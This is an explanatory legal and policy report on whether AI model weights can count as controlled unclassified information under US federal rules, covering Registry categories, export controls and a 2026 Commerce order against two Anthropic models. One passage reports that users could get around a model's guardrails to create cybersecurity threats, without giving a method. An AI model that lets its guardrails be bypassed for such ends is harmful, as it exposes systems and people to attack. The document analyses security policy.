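# Controlled Unclassified Information and AI Model Weights

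## What is controlled unclassified information, and why apply it to model weights?

Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is unclassified information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits US federal agencies to protect. Examples include Social Security numbers and information that could expose weaknesses in critical infrastructure (Starks, 2026, *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data*). The National Archives runs a single program for the whole executive branch that sets the rules for marking, storing and sharing this information and for eventually releasing it from control.

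AI companies now hold some of the most valuable unclassified information in the United States in their model weights, the learned numbers that make a trained model work. Under the present regulation, the government cannot designate these weights as controlled unclassified information (CUI) if they are private weights, meaning weights that a company developed at its own expense, for its own purposes, and keeps on its own systems. CUI covers only information that the government creates or holds, or that someone else creates or holds for it. An agency's copy of a company's weights may still be CUI even though the identical file on the company's servers is not, and weights that a contractor trains for an agency may be CUI as well.

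### What a thief gets

RAND, a research organisation that studied the security of model weights in 2024, describes them as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. Training a leading model takes enormous amounts of computing, and the weights are the result. They are stored as files that can run to terabytes, but copying them would be trivial for someone with unrestricted access, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*.

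Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. A company that serves its model over the internet can refuse requests, watch for abuse and close accounts, but it can't do any of this to someone running a stolen copy. An article in Just Security says an adversary with the weights could deploy the model without restrictions, modify it for malicious purposes, or study it to build a competitor. Securing the weights would not address another risk the article raises, that a foreign user may be able to extract dangerous technical information from a model through its ordinary public interface.

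There is less public evidence of theft than the level of concern might suggest. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* cites a 2023 breach of OpenAI's internal messaging system, which exposed design details, and the 2024 charges against a former Google employee for stealing AI trade secrets. As the article describes them, neither case involved the weights of a leading model. According to a 2025 article in War on the Rocks, Chinese intelligence services can probably already access American weights and model designs, but this is a judgement about their capabilities and does not rest on a documented theft. Because a company cannot recall a stolen copy, it makes sense to consider protection before a clear case emerges.

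### Classified, controlled and uncontrolled

Federal agencies sort their information into three classes. Classified information is information that agencies must mark as classified and protect from disclosure under either the Atomic Energy Act or Executive Order 13526, the current presidential order on national security secrets. Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is unclassified information that some other legal authority requires or permits agencies to control. The rest is called "uncontrolled unclassified information". Agencies must still handle it under the general federal law on information security, but they may not put special limits on who sees it.

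CUI and classified information are defined on different principles, so the three categories are not simply levels of sensitivity. An official classifies information by judging that its disclosure would damage national security. For CUI, the regulation that governs the program, 32 CFR Part 2002 (Part 2002 from here on), requires a law, regulation or government-wide policy that covers the kind of information in question. An agency head's general power to make decisions and assess risks does not meet this requirement; eCFR's *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* (2016), in the government's online edition of its regulations, expressly excludes it. An agency therefore can't treat a file as CUI solely because it thinks the file is dangerous.

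A person needs a security clearance to see classified information, whereas the basic test for access to CUI is a "lawful government purpose". This means any activity that the government authorises or recognises as within its own legal authority or that of bodies such as state police. Particular laws can add further restrictions.

### Where the program came from

Before the CUI program, agencies created many labels of their own, such as "sensitive but unclassified" and "for official use only," and the rules for a given label varied by agency. Center for Effective Government's *Administration Identifies Unclassified Information to be Safeguarded* traces the push for reform to the attacks of September 11, 2001, which showed that poor communication between agencies had left the country more exposed. A presidential memorandum of May 2008 made a first attempt at a common system under the CUI name.

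President Obama rescinded that memorandum on 4 November 2010 and replaced it with Executive Order 13556. In the order, he called the old arrangements an "inefficient, confusing patchwork" and wrote that agencies often hid their policies from public view (Federal Register, 2010). The order made the CUI categories the only labels agencies may use to control unclassified information. It also named the National Archives as executive agent, responsible for carrying out the order and checking that agencies comply. Each agency then had 180 days to submit a list of the labels it wanted to keep, with the legal basis for each. If there is significant doubt about whether information should be CUI, agencies must not designate it as CUI.

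The National Archives delegated the work to its Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which also oversees the classification system. The first public list of categories came out on 4 November 2011, the last day the order allowed. Price (2011) relayed the announcement to librarians and researchers in *New From NARA*. ISOO proposed the detailed rules in 2015 and issued them in September 2016 as the National Archives' *Controlled Unclassified Information* (2016), the final rule that created Part 2002. In October 2026, sixteen years after the order, Starks reported that a rule to put uniform CUI terms into contracts across most of the government was still pending.

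The order is still in force. The Federal Register's editorial notes on it showed no amendment or revocation in July 2026, and no replacement appears to have followed by December. A notice from ISOO (2026), dated 30 March, cites the order and Part 2002 as the current law on handling CUI.

### The Registry, and two kinds of CUI

The categories are now listed in the CUI Registry, a public website. A category is a type of information that some authority lets agencies control and that ISOO has approved and listed. Each entry describes the information, cites the authority and gives the marking. Agencies may designate information as CUI only under a listed category, so even a sensitive file cannot be CUI if it fits no entry.

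Secret categories are impossible under this design. The Federation of American Scientists welcomed this in *“Controlled Unclassified Information” Is Coming* (2015), and also noted that the program gives an outside body a way to check whether an agency's controls are valid, and that classification has no comparable procedure.

The log of Registry changes on the National Archives' *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* page records a new category for financial supervision information in September 2018 and, on the same day, the grouping of four existing categories under a "Defense" heading. ISOO does not add entries just because a subject has become important. In a reply to an industry association, on the blog page headed *Michael D. Thomas Appointed Director of the Information Security Oversight Office*, the office told members of the public who want more or less information protected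 to seek changes in the underlying laws and regulations, after which the Registry will follow. Anyone who wants an entry for model weights would therefore first have to seek a change in law or regulation.

CUI comes in two kinds, depending on how much the authorizing authority spells out.

- **CUI Basic** is information that the authority tells or allows agencies to protect without saying how. The program's uniform rules fill the gap. A Social Security number in an agency's files is Basic where the law behind it simply requires the agency to keep it confidential.
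- **CUI Specified** is information whose authority sets handling rules of its own. Tax returns are the familiar case. Tax law itself lays down who may see a return, and Bureauify's *CUI Categories*, a reference site for contractors, notes that unauthorised disclosure is a federal felony.

Specified rules may differ from the uniform Basic rules without being stricter, and the Basic rules apply to anything the Specified rules don't cover. When it replied to the association some years ago, ISOO counted 125 categories, 65 with only Basic authorities and 60 with at least one Specified authority. It wanted to move more of them to Basic, and it warned that any new authority with its own special protections would have to clear "a very high threshold". That is awkward for weights, because anyone designing rules against the theft of frontier models would probably want special protections, which the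 office that runs the Registry prefers to avoid.

### What designation does to a file

Designation has four main effects under Part 2002. The agency that makes or approves the designation must ensure that the file carries a CUI marking and shows which agency controls it. Anyone authorised to hold the file must take reasonable precautions against unauthorised disclosure, which for electronic files includes meeting federal computer security standards. Holders may share the file only for a lawful government purpose and within any limits the authorising authority sets. The designating agency should decontrol the file as soon as practicable once it no longer needs protection.

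Information can be decontrolled without being published, and it remains controlled after a leak. When an agency receives a request for a document under the Freedom of Information Act, it must decide whether to release the document based on that act, regardless of any CUI marking.

### Why anyone would want this for weights

CUI appeals mainly because it is a middle option between ordinary commercial security and classification. Under ordinary commercial security, each company decides how much protection its weights deserve and pays for it. Competition discourages spending on security, and a company does not bear all the harm if a foreign military gets its model. AI Frontiers sketches what classification could look like for a government-run AI project, with weights kept in purpose-built, fortress-like data centres modelled on the secure rooms where officials read highly classified material.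 This would be nearly unworkable for a commercial product with a very large number of users. The engineers would need clearances, most foreign staff would have to leave, and it is hard to see how the company would keep serving the public.

CUI seems to avoid these problems. It requires no clearances, its categories are public, and thousands of contractors have already had to learn its baseline rules. If so, the government could require decent protection without making an AI laboratory operate like a weapons laboratory.

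The CUI system may not run smoothly even for the information it already covers. One industry source told Starks that many contractors don't know exactly what CUI is, "despite their best efforts", and that agencies do not always mark it clearly. Weights might be easier to identify than most material, since a finished model is a definite set of files. It would be harder to decide which other versions count, because a developer saves many intermediate versions during training and customers make modified versions afterwards.

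### Has anyone proposed it?

As of December 2026, there appears to be no public proposal from an agency, Congress or anyone outside government to designate private model weights as CUI. Some proposals do borrow the CUI program's security rules or try to reach the same goal in other ways.

RAND's work on securing weights is the clearest example of borrowing CUI standards. It set out five security levels for AI developers, and the *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) notes that the third level refers to NIST SP 800-171 "or an equivalent". This National Institute of Standards and Technology document is the federal standard for protecting CUI on computer systems outside the government. The profile gives developers similar advice, and its benchmarks for unreleased weights include SP 800-172, a supplement with tougher requirements for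 CUI. A company can follow either standard without anyone designating its weights as CUI, and doing so doesn't change their legal status.

Congress has come closest to an official measure. Section 1513 of the defense policy act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, requires the Defense Department to write a security framework for the AI it acquires. The statutory text, archived in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), lists model weights among the things to protect. It also requires the department to build, as far as feasible, on existing schemes, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), under which defense contractors show that they meet the security rules for CUI. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026), a law firm's client alert, makes that comparison in its title. But the section does not designate weights as CUI, and it binds only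 companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department under a contract or other agreement. For the most capable systems, it also aims for stronger protection than CUI receives, similar to that of national security systems, the government's own computers for military and intelligence work.

Policy researchers have mostly studied options other than CUI designation. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), another RAND report, compares four ways to raise security at AI companies, none of which is CUI designation: standards that a new law would impose on high-risk developers, an authorisation that developers would need before selling to the government, certification by an industry body, and voluntary cooperation. Mitch, Malone and colleagues expect the new law to bring the most security and the heaviest burden. They also point out that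 developers can avoid the authorisation requirement if they don't want federal business. The same is true of CUI rules, insofar as those reach companies through contracts.

The executive branch has so far chosen cooperation. The White House's June memorandum, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), directs defense and intelligence officials to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to help secure the most advanced AI. The help may include threat intelligence, personnel vetting and joint security exercises. The memorandum mentions neither weights nor CUI. ISOO's March notice covers both AI and CUI. It bars agency staff from entering CUI into AI systems that are internet-enabled or connected to infrastructure outside the agency's control, but it does not address whether a model's own weights could be CUI.

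## Does the definition reach weights a company makes for itself?

The definition does not reach weights a company makes for itself, provided that no agency commissioned them and none holds a copy. Section 2002.4(h) of Part 2002 defines CUI as information that has a link to the government and that some legal authority requires or permits agencies to control. The same paragraph excludes information that private organisations generate and keep for themselves. Private weights lack the link and also fall within the exclusion. The definition becomes harder to apply once a company starts dealing with agencies, mainly because of the words "for", "or" and "possessed".

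### The link to the government

In the current text on eCFR, information has the required link to the government if the government creates or possesses it, or if someone else does so "for or on behalf of the Government". An inspector's notes have this link because an agency employee wrote them. A company's tax return has it once the tax authority receives the return. Survey results have it if an agency hired a contractor to carry out the survey.

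Part 2002 doesn't define "for", but paragraph (hh) defines "on behalf of an agency". An outside organisation acts on an agency's behalf when it runs a computer system, or maintains or collects information, to process, store or transmit "Federal information". The work must also be more than "incidental to providing a service or product to the Government". A company that runs an agency's payroll database would meet this test because handling the agency's records is its whole job. A furniture supplier that keeps a list of the federal offices it delivers to probably would not.

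The exception for incidental work helps determine which security standard applies, as the National Archives (NARA, 2016) explains in the preamble to the final rule, the commentary published before the legal text. Systems that outsiders run on an agency's behalf must meet the standards for the government's own systems. When an outsider handles CUI without acting on an agency's behalf, the agency must instead write NIST SP 800-171, the standard for non-federal systems, into the agreement. A supplier can therefore hold CUI even though its handling is incidental to a sale, and a lab could not rely on this exception alone to keep its weights out of the program.

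The lab has a simpler answer: its own weights are not federal information. Part 2002 doesn't define that term either. In 2015, the Association of American Universities and the Council on Governmental Relations asked NIST to clarify it. They argued that information is federal only if the government owns it or a contract requires its delivery. The regulation does not adopt this test, but private weights would clearly fail it, and it is hard to think of a plausible meaning of "Federal information" that would include them.

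### The authority to control it

Under paragraph (nn), a law, regulation or government-wide policy can require or permit control without using the word "control". A law does so if it exempts a kind of record from disclosure, provides that an agency "may" release it, or makes an agency "responsible for protecting" it. This makes an authority easier to find than the formal wording suggests.

However, the permission must be specific. The bar on relying on an agency's general powers applies "regardless of the source", so even a broad mission that Congress wrote into law is not enough.

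The authority must also concern what agencies do with the information. If Congress ordered AI companies to guard their weights but did not mention copies the government holds, the law would be a doubtful basis for CUI, because the definition depends on controls that "an agency" must or may apply.

Commercial secrecy is not an authority either. In 2016, NARA gave "vendor proprietary information" as an example of information that did not qualify because it was not on the Registry. Whether a Registry category could describe weights today is a separate question that matters only for weights with a link to the government.

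### How private information came to be excluded

The National Archives' draft rule of May 2015 counted any unclassified information as CUI if a law, regulation or government-wide policy required protecting it or limiting its sharing, regardless of who made or held it. The draft applied to agencies and to those who received CUI from them, so private companies would not suddenly have had new duties. But on its face, the definition covered a hospital's patient files as well as an agency's, wherever a law required someone to protect them.

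AAU and COGR (2015) pointed out that their member universities may themselves originate CUI, such as student records. Under the draft, agencies were to sign information-sharing agreements with outsiders, and the associations could not tell how this would work when the outsider had produced the information.

The National Archives (NARA) received 29 written responses to the draft, containing 245 comments, many of them about how far the rule reached beyond government. NARA replied that information outsiders produce themselves, and do not make or keep for the government, "by definition does not constitute Federal CUI", and that a contract covering CUI would not reach it either. NARA had "slightly revised" the definition to make this clearer. It did not identify in its reply which comments prompted the change, so the universities' letter is only a likely contributor.

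The revision was larger than "slightly" implies, since it added both the link to the government and the exclusion. But NARA presented it as clarifying an existing limit. If that is right, the exclusion guards against misreading, and private weights would fall outside the definition even without it. A preamble is good evidence of what the agency meant, though it does not have the force of the regulation.

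### One awkward "or"

The exclusion covers information that a "non-executive branch entity", which includes any private American company, keeps in its own systems, if the information "did not come from, or was not created or possessed by or for," an agency or someone acting for one. The sensible reading is that the information must neither have come from an agency nor have been made or held by or for one. Read literally, the "or" means that meeting either condition is enough. The exclusion would then cover a report that a contractor writes for an agency, as long as it stayed on the contractor's computers, because the report did not come from the agency. That can't be right, because the definition expressly includes information that outsiders create for the government.

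Private weights meet the exclusion on both readings. The readings differ when an agency obtains a copy, because it has then "possessed" the information. On the sensible reading, the exclusion might no longer protect the company's original.

The Aerospace Industries Association (2025), which represents aerospace and defense manufacturers, raised this worry about a proposed contract rule that used the same exclusion. It warned that a company's own information "may be treated as CUI" if the government merely possessed it outside any contract. The company might then have to apply federal security standards to its own trade secrets. The association has an interest in a narrow rule, but its reading of the words is fair. Its main remedy is less convincing, because changing "for" an agency to "specifically for" in the exclusion would leave "possessed by" untouched. Its further proposal to exclude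 technical data and software relating to commercial products and services would have helped an AI company more.

The preamble supports the opposite reading. In it, NARA described the test as whether the outsider created, collected or possessed the information for the government. A company that gives an agency a copy of its weights doesn't begin to hold the original for the government. This is probably the better reading of the whole definition, and it leaves the company's own file outside the program even if the agency's copy is CUI. Nobody appears to have settled the question authoritatively.

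A newer draft of the contract rule might settle the question for government purchasing. *Proposed FAR Part 40 Rule* (Cassidy, Fein and colleagues, 2026) describes the version published in June 2026 by the Federal Acquisition Regulatory Council, which writes the government's purchasing rules. This version would exclude information that a contractor keeps in its own systems and that did not come from a government agency. The earlier words about who else created or possessed the information do not appear in the paper's summary. The draft would also exclude information that no law, regulation or government policy specifically requires the contractor to control. Under that wording, giving an agency a copy would not change how the rule treats the company's original.

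The draft would not amend Part 2002, however, so contractors could face two definitions of CUI, with the same file counting as CUI under one but not the other. EDUCAUSE, a higher education technology association, objected to the January 2025 version for this reason. It wanted the purchasing rules to use the Part 2002 definition and to put any exceptions in a separate provision.

### Duties that arrive only by agreement

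A company also has a defence that does not depend on the definition, because under section 2002.1(f), Part 2002 applies directly only to executive branch agencies. It applies indirectly to outsiders who receive CUI when an agency writes the requirements into an agreement with them. eCFR lists contracts, grants, licences, certificates and memoranda of understanding among the possible forms of agreement. For contractors, the January 2025 proposal in the Federal Register (2025) explains that the CUI program must become part of how agencies define what they need, invite bids and award contracts.

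The program has little power without an agreement. Under the 2015 draft, an agency that had to share CUI with someone who had not signed one was to tell the recipient that the government "strongly encourages" protection. But the laws behind particular categories may impose their own duties and penalties, and NARA noted that they did so before the CUI program existed.

An agreement can impose CUI duties on a company, but it can't turn ordinary information into CUI. NARA accepted that contracts for work involving no CUI should not include CUI requirements, and told contractors who find such requirements included by mistake to object through normal contracting channels. An agency could still negotiate a clause requiring a lab to protect its weights to the same standard, but that contractual duty would not make the weights CUI.

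### A lab that works only for itself

A lab might train a model with investors' money, on data it gathered and computers it owns, and then sell access to the public. No agency created or possesses the weights, and the lab made them for its own business and isn't storing them for the government. The weights therefore fall outside the definition, and there is no need to look for an authority. The exclusion confirms this result, and without an agreement the lab would have no duties under Part 2002 anyway.

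Renting servers from a private company, as many companies do, doesn't create the link to the government that CUI requires. It is not obvious that a file in another company's data centre sits in the lab's "own systems", but that exclusion matters only for information that would otherwise be CUI.

The training data may also include public federal documents such as patents and agency reports, but this probably doesn't mean that the weights partly "came from" an agency. NARA treats a document based on CUI as CUI only if it contains controlled information, and a public report contains none. Training on controlled government data would raise a harder question, which is better discussed with weights made under contract.

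### Weights that matter to national security

Weights do not meet the present definition just because they are important. In the preamble, NARA even wrote, "There is no such thing as unclassified national security information". The most natural argument for coverage is that the weights of a leading model are too important to leave outside any federal system of control, which may be a good argument for new rules.

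That sentence has a narrower context than its wording suggests. NARA was explaining why the Registry does not cite the policies of the Committee on National Security Systems, which sets security rules for the government's military and intelligence computers. It said those policies concern only classified information, though it acknowledged that national security systems can also hold CUI. So unclassified information can matter to national security and still be CUI, but it needs an authority of its own.

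A better guide is NARA's answer to a commenter who feared that law enforcement agencies would lose control of their investigative files. NARA replied that an agency cannot limit the sharing of a kind of investigative information, however sensitive, unless a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits it to. NARA also said it could not fill the gap itself, because the CUI program organises existing authorities and creates no new ones. If an agency can't control its own sensitive files just because they are important, it can hardly control a company's weights for that reason.

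Supporters of coverage might reply that the required authority is easier to supply than the link to the government, since a government-wide policy can serve as the authority and can permit controls indirectly. But a new policy on model weights would not create that link. The executive branch would also have to change the definition, which raises the separate question of whether it could do so without Congress.

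### Labs that also sell to the government

If the same lab has federal customers, its contracts with them do not turn everything it owns into CUI, because the definition applies to each item of information separately. When officials use a model over the internet, the prompts and documents they send may be CUI, and the lab may hold them for the agency. The weights that process them are still the lab's product. The lab developed the weights for its customers in general and keeps them on its own servers.

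The definition leaves "for" undefined, so an agency might claim that a lab which maintains a model to fulfil a federal contract possesses its weights "for" the government. That reading would also cover a contractor's accounting software and factory machinery designs whenever it used them on a federal order. NARA's statement that self-generated information stays outside the program would then mean very little. The agency's argument gets stronger as the work becomes more specific to the agency, and a model that a lab trains to an agency's order is a different case from one it makes for itself.

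Cassidy and colleagues report that the pending contract rule's CUI clauses would not apply to purchases of commercially available off-the-shelf items, which are goods the government buys in the same form as the public. This exemption would help most sellers of standard products, but a lab might not benefit because access to a hosted model looks more like a service than an item. The Aerospace Industries Association called the line between off-the-shelf items and other commercial products artificial and wanted the exemption to cover commercial products and services generally.

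### Weights that an agency marks anyway

Neither an agency's declaration nor a lab's own marking would make the lab's private weights CUI. Under the eCFR text, designating information as CUI means determining that a specific item falls into a listed category, and misuse may include marking information as CUI when it does not qualify. NARA has likewise said that the status of information derived from other documents depends on the information itself and the law that covers it. Information that qualifies as CUI keeps that status even if an agency forgets to mark it.

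Agencies have tried to stretch the CUI categories before. In 2017, the Department of Homeland Security proposed a contract rule that included new ones. EDUCAUSE's *DHS CUI Provisions Would Deviate from the Federal Standard* reproduces a complaint from higher education associations that many of the new categories did not match anything in the Registry. The rule covered information held by contractors, which might at least have had a link to the government. Still, the episode suggests that an agency's use of the CUI label does not prove that the label is valid.

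A lab that received such a declaration would have an imperfect remedy. Agencies must run a process for challenging designations, and NARA confirmed that authorised holders outside government can use it, that they can do so anonymously, and that agencies may not retaliate. An unresolved challenge can go to the office that runs the CUI program and beyond. But an authorised holder is someone with permission to designate or handle CUI, so a lab would have to use a procedure meant for holders of CUI to argue that it holds none.

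The lab could not sue on the basis of Part 2002 either, because under section 2002.1(h) the regulation creates no rights enforceable against the government. It would need another ground, perhaps the general law against unlawful agency action. If the lab had no agreement with the agency, it could also ignore the marking, since Part 2002 would impose no duty on it, though it might comply anyway if it hoped to win federal contracts.

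## Which existing categories could describe model weights?

Once weights have a link to the government, the closest category for most of them is General Proprietary Business Information, which covers trade secrets and product designs. The Export Controlled category fits only weights that export law restricts. In November 2026, the Commerce Department removed the one entry on its control list that named model weights. Categories for military technical information and for weaknesses in computer systems could cover weights that a developer builds for those purposes.

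The National Archives listed 126 categories in March 2026, nine of them provisional, in 20 groupings such as Defense, Privacy and Tax. No category title mentions artificial intelligence, algorithms or software. The list is uneven because it follows existing laws that let agencies protect particular kinds of information. For example, it has categories for ocean carriers' service contracts and surveys of pesticide producers.

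The table assumes that an agency, or someone acting for one, holds the weights.

| Category | Authority | Basic or Specified | Do weights fit? | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Proprietary Business Information | Varies with the information | Either | Yes by description, if the company keeps them secret | Whether a listed law covers the agency's copy |
| Export Controlled | Export laws and regulations, including the Commerce Control List | Either | Only if export law restricts them | A control-list entry that covers them |
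| Controlled Technical Information | 48 CFR 252.204-7012 | Specified | Yes, if they have a military or space application and are subject to controls | The model's purpose, and any Defense Department distribution statement |
| Information Systems Vulnerability Information | 44 USC 3554 and 3555(f) | Basic | Rarely | Whether they reveal weaknesses in a particular system |
| Information Systems Vulnerability Information - Homeland | Provisional approval only | Basic | Possibly, for technology that Homeland Security relies on | Whether release would harm that department's work |

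### Company secrets

The National Archives' *CUI Category* page for General Proprietary Business Information describes material about "a company's products, business, or activities". Its examples include trade secrets, product research and development, and designs for existing and future products. The weights of a closed model (one whose developer does not publish them) fit this description easily.

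Even if a category's description fits the weights, an official still has to find a listed authority that covers the particular file, because commercial secrecy is not an authority in itself. The listed authority determines whether the file is Basic or Specified. An agency that receives weights for testing might rely on a different law, and follow different handling rules, than an agency that obtains them in an investigation.

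The Defense Department's version of the entry, DoD CUI Program's *General Proprietary Business Information*, requires a warning that the document may contain trade secrets exempt from public disclosure. The warning limits use to evaluation, or to the terms of a financial assistance or loan agreement with the company that submitted the information. This wording assumes that a company has handed something over and wants the government to keep it secret. (Protected Critical Infrastructure Information, a separate category for material that companies volunteer, starts from the same assumption.)

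The best-fitting category mainly protects a company from careless officials, whereas people who want federal controls on weights usually worry that the company itself will be careless. The category also gives the government little control over publication, because a company that releases its weights publicly no longer has a secret to protect.

### Technical information with a military use

Controlled Technical Information is a better match for weights that a contractor builds for the armed forces. The National Archives' *CUI Category* page defines it as technical information "with military or space application" that is subject to controls on its access, use or release. The category's authority is a clause in Defense Department contracts, and it is always CUI Specified.

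Weights probably count as technical information. The definition covers technical data and computer software, and its examples include data sets, source code and executable code. Weights are not quite any of these, since they are numbers that a separate program loads, but it would be odd to protect the program and not the file that makes it useful.

It is harder to say when weights have a military application. A model that a contractor trains to identify armoured vehicles in drone footage has one under any interpretation. A general-purpose model could help an army plan supply routes, but so could a spreadsheet, and if a possible military use were enough, the category would cover most commercial software. The more sensible test is what the developer built or adapted the weights to do.

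The information must also be subject to controls. The page calls for one of the Defense Department's distribution statements B to F, standard notices that limit who may receive a technical document. If the department has assigned one to a set of weights, there is little room to dispute that they qualify. A model that the department buys on ordinary commercial terms probably has no such statement.

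Controlled Technical Information excludes information that is lawfully available to the public without restrictions. If the Army downloads an openly published model, those weights are not in this category, but a version the Army then trains for targeting could be.

### Weaknesses in computer systems

A model that is very good at hacking might fall under Information Systems Vulnerability Information. According to the National Archives' *CUI Category* page, this category covers information that, without protection, "could result in adverse effects to information systems". The international law firm HSF Kramer notes reports that Anthropic's Mythos model found flaws in widely used systems that human researchers had missed for decades. Someone who stole those weights could use them to damage information systems.

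This reading is too broad, because it would also cover a good textbook on hacking. The category's title limits it to vulnerabilities. The category's two authorities come from the federal law on information security, which makes agencies responsible for protecting their own information and systems. If a model finds flaws in an agency's network, the list of flaws clearly belongs in the category. The weights are the tool that found the flaws, and they would belong only if someone could use them to learn about weaknesses in a particular system. That might happen if an agency had trained the model on its own security reports.

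The Department of Homeland Security has a provisional version with looser wording. According to the National Archives' *CUI Category* page, it covers "developing or current technology" whose release could hinder the department's objectives or compromise a technological advantage. This is perhaps the Registry's closest description of what people fear about stolen weights.

But the wording concerns one department's objectives, so any other agency would struggle to justify using it. The entry also cites no law, regulation or government-wide policy, only a provisional approval dated 7 September 2018. That would be a weak basis for controlling something as valuable as a frontier model.

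### How export law reaches private property

Export control differs from the other candidates because the laws behind it already bind private companies, whether or not they have a government contract. The two main sets of regulations are the State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which cover weapons and related technical data, and the Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations, which cover dual-use items (those with both civilian and military uses).

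Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the dual-use rules and keeps the Commerce Control List, which gives each kind of controlled item a classification number. A company checks the item's number, destination and customer to find out whether it needs a licence.

If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, the law can treat the release as a "deemed export", even though nothing crosses a border. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* gives an example in which a transfer to a Canadian in Canada may need no licence, the same transfer to a South African in the United States may be a deemed export, and a transfer to a Russian in Russia may be illegal.

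The Registry's Export Controlled category draws on these laws. The Defense Department's page on the category, DoD CUI Program's *Export Controlled*, defines it as unclassified information about items, technology or software whose export could be expected to harm national security and nonproliferation objectives. The page lists 19 authorities but doesn't mark which are Basic and which are Specified. The National Archives list shows both markings for the category, so whether information is Basic or Specified depends on the authority that applies.

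Some of the 19 are plainly about what agencies do with information, such as 10 USC 130(a), which lets the Defense Department withhold certain military technical data from the public. Others are less obvious choices, such as the Commerce Control List, which covers which exports need a licence and not how agencies store files. Its inclusion suggests that the CUI program accepts a restriction on private exporters as a reason for agencies to control their own copies.

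If the Commerce Control List had an entry for model weights, agencies could probably treat their copies as CUI under an existing category.

A second category, Export Controlled Research, is less useful because it is a poor fit for a file that a company means to keep secret. The National Archives' *CUI Category* page for it lists a single Basic authority, 15 CFR 734.8(b), from the part of the dual-use rules on fundamental research, which researchers ordinarily mean to publish.

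### The rise and fall of 4E091

The Commerce Control List had an entry for model weights for almost two years. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, Commerce issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule. Much of it concerned advanced chips, but the Bureau of Industry and Security said in its official summary that it was also adding a control on weights for "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models".

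The classification number for these weights was 4E091, where 4 is the category for computers and E is the group for technology. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) describes it as covering closed-weight models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations (single steps of arithmetic).

This threshold measures how much computing went into training, which is only a rough guide to what the finished model can do. The rule partly corrected for this. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that the rule exempted models with openly available weights. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the most advanced open ones, even if their training had passed the threshold. There is little point in guarding a closed model when anyone can download a better one. This second exemption meant that the rule would cover fewer closed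 models as open models improved.

A licence exception called AIA further weakened the control by letting companies headquartered in the United States and certain allied countries export the controlled weights without applying for a licence, except to countries under an arms embargo. An American lab could therefore have put its weights in many foreign data centres, though BIS meant to impose strict security conditions on storage abroad.

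BIS also tried to block some indirect routes. Faegre Drinker describes a new "foreign direct product" rule for weights. Rules of this type extend American export controls to certain items that companies produce abroad with American technology. BIS also issued a new warning to American cloud companies about customers that are US subsidiaries of foreign firms. Such a customer could train a large model on servers in the United States and then take the weights away. The regulatory text in ETO AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* ties this warning specifically to models whose weights fall under 4E091.

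Companies never had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. According to the Government Accountability Office, the rule took effect on 13 January 2025, and the main compliance date was 15 May. Commerce announced on 13 May that it was rescinding the rule. Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reported that officials at the Bureau of Industry and Security had instructions not to enforce it and that a formal notice would follow.

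The formal rescission took another eighteen months. Until then, 4E091 remained in the regulations although the agency had promised to ignore it, which left the position unclear. Pillsbury, another law firm, wrote that companies had to make "risk-based decisions" about whether to comply. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the head of GAO to determine whether Commerce's press release was itself a rule.

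Commerce formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule in a rule that is mostly about chips and cloud computing. That rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), states that the AI Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the rescission removed 4E091. The removal took effect on 19 November 2026, although the public can comment on the new rule until 19 January 2027.

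The new rule restricts computing power instead. For example, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will supply large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China. This may make it harder for those companies to train a strong model, but it would not stop them from running a stolen one on chips they already have.

Export law can still require a licence for weights that have no entry on the Commerce Control List if they are going to an embargoed country, a prohibited customer or a weapons programme. Weights trained for a weapon could also fall under the State Department's arms regulations. But an ordinary commercial model no longer has an entry on the list that would make an agency's copy Export Controlled CUI.

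### The restriction on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Commerce has also restricted particular models by direct order to their developer. On 12 June 2026 it told Anthropic that the company needed a licence to export two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, to any foreign person. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) notes that the requirement covered foreign persons inside the United States as well as abroad.

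HSF Kramer describes Fable 5 as essentially Mythos with guardrails for public use. According to the firm, Commerce acted after reports that users could get around those guardrails and use the model to create cybersecurity threats. Commerce gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide.

On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to give a limited set of vetted users access to Mythos 5, and on 30 June Commerce lifted the controls on both models. *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported the decision the next day. HSF Kramer calls the episode the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier AI models.

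The legal basis is only partly clear. Commerce used its export control powers, and the order resembles an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell a particular company that it needs a licence for a particular product, beyond what the published rules require. BIS sent Nvidia such letters in 2025 about products bound for China. Such an order would not need an entry on the control list. 4E091 is very unlikely to have been the basis, since BIS stated five months later that nobody had ever enforced the rule that created it.

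The most doubtful step was treating the use of a hosted model as an export. Fable 5's customers sent prompts and received answers, but they did not receive the model, whose weights stayed on servers under Anthropic's control. The answers themselves can be exports, and Just Security argues that a model's output falls under export control whenever its content meets the legal definition of controlled technical information. But the order covered all answers, and most contain no such information.

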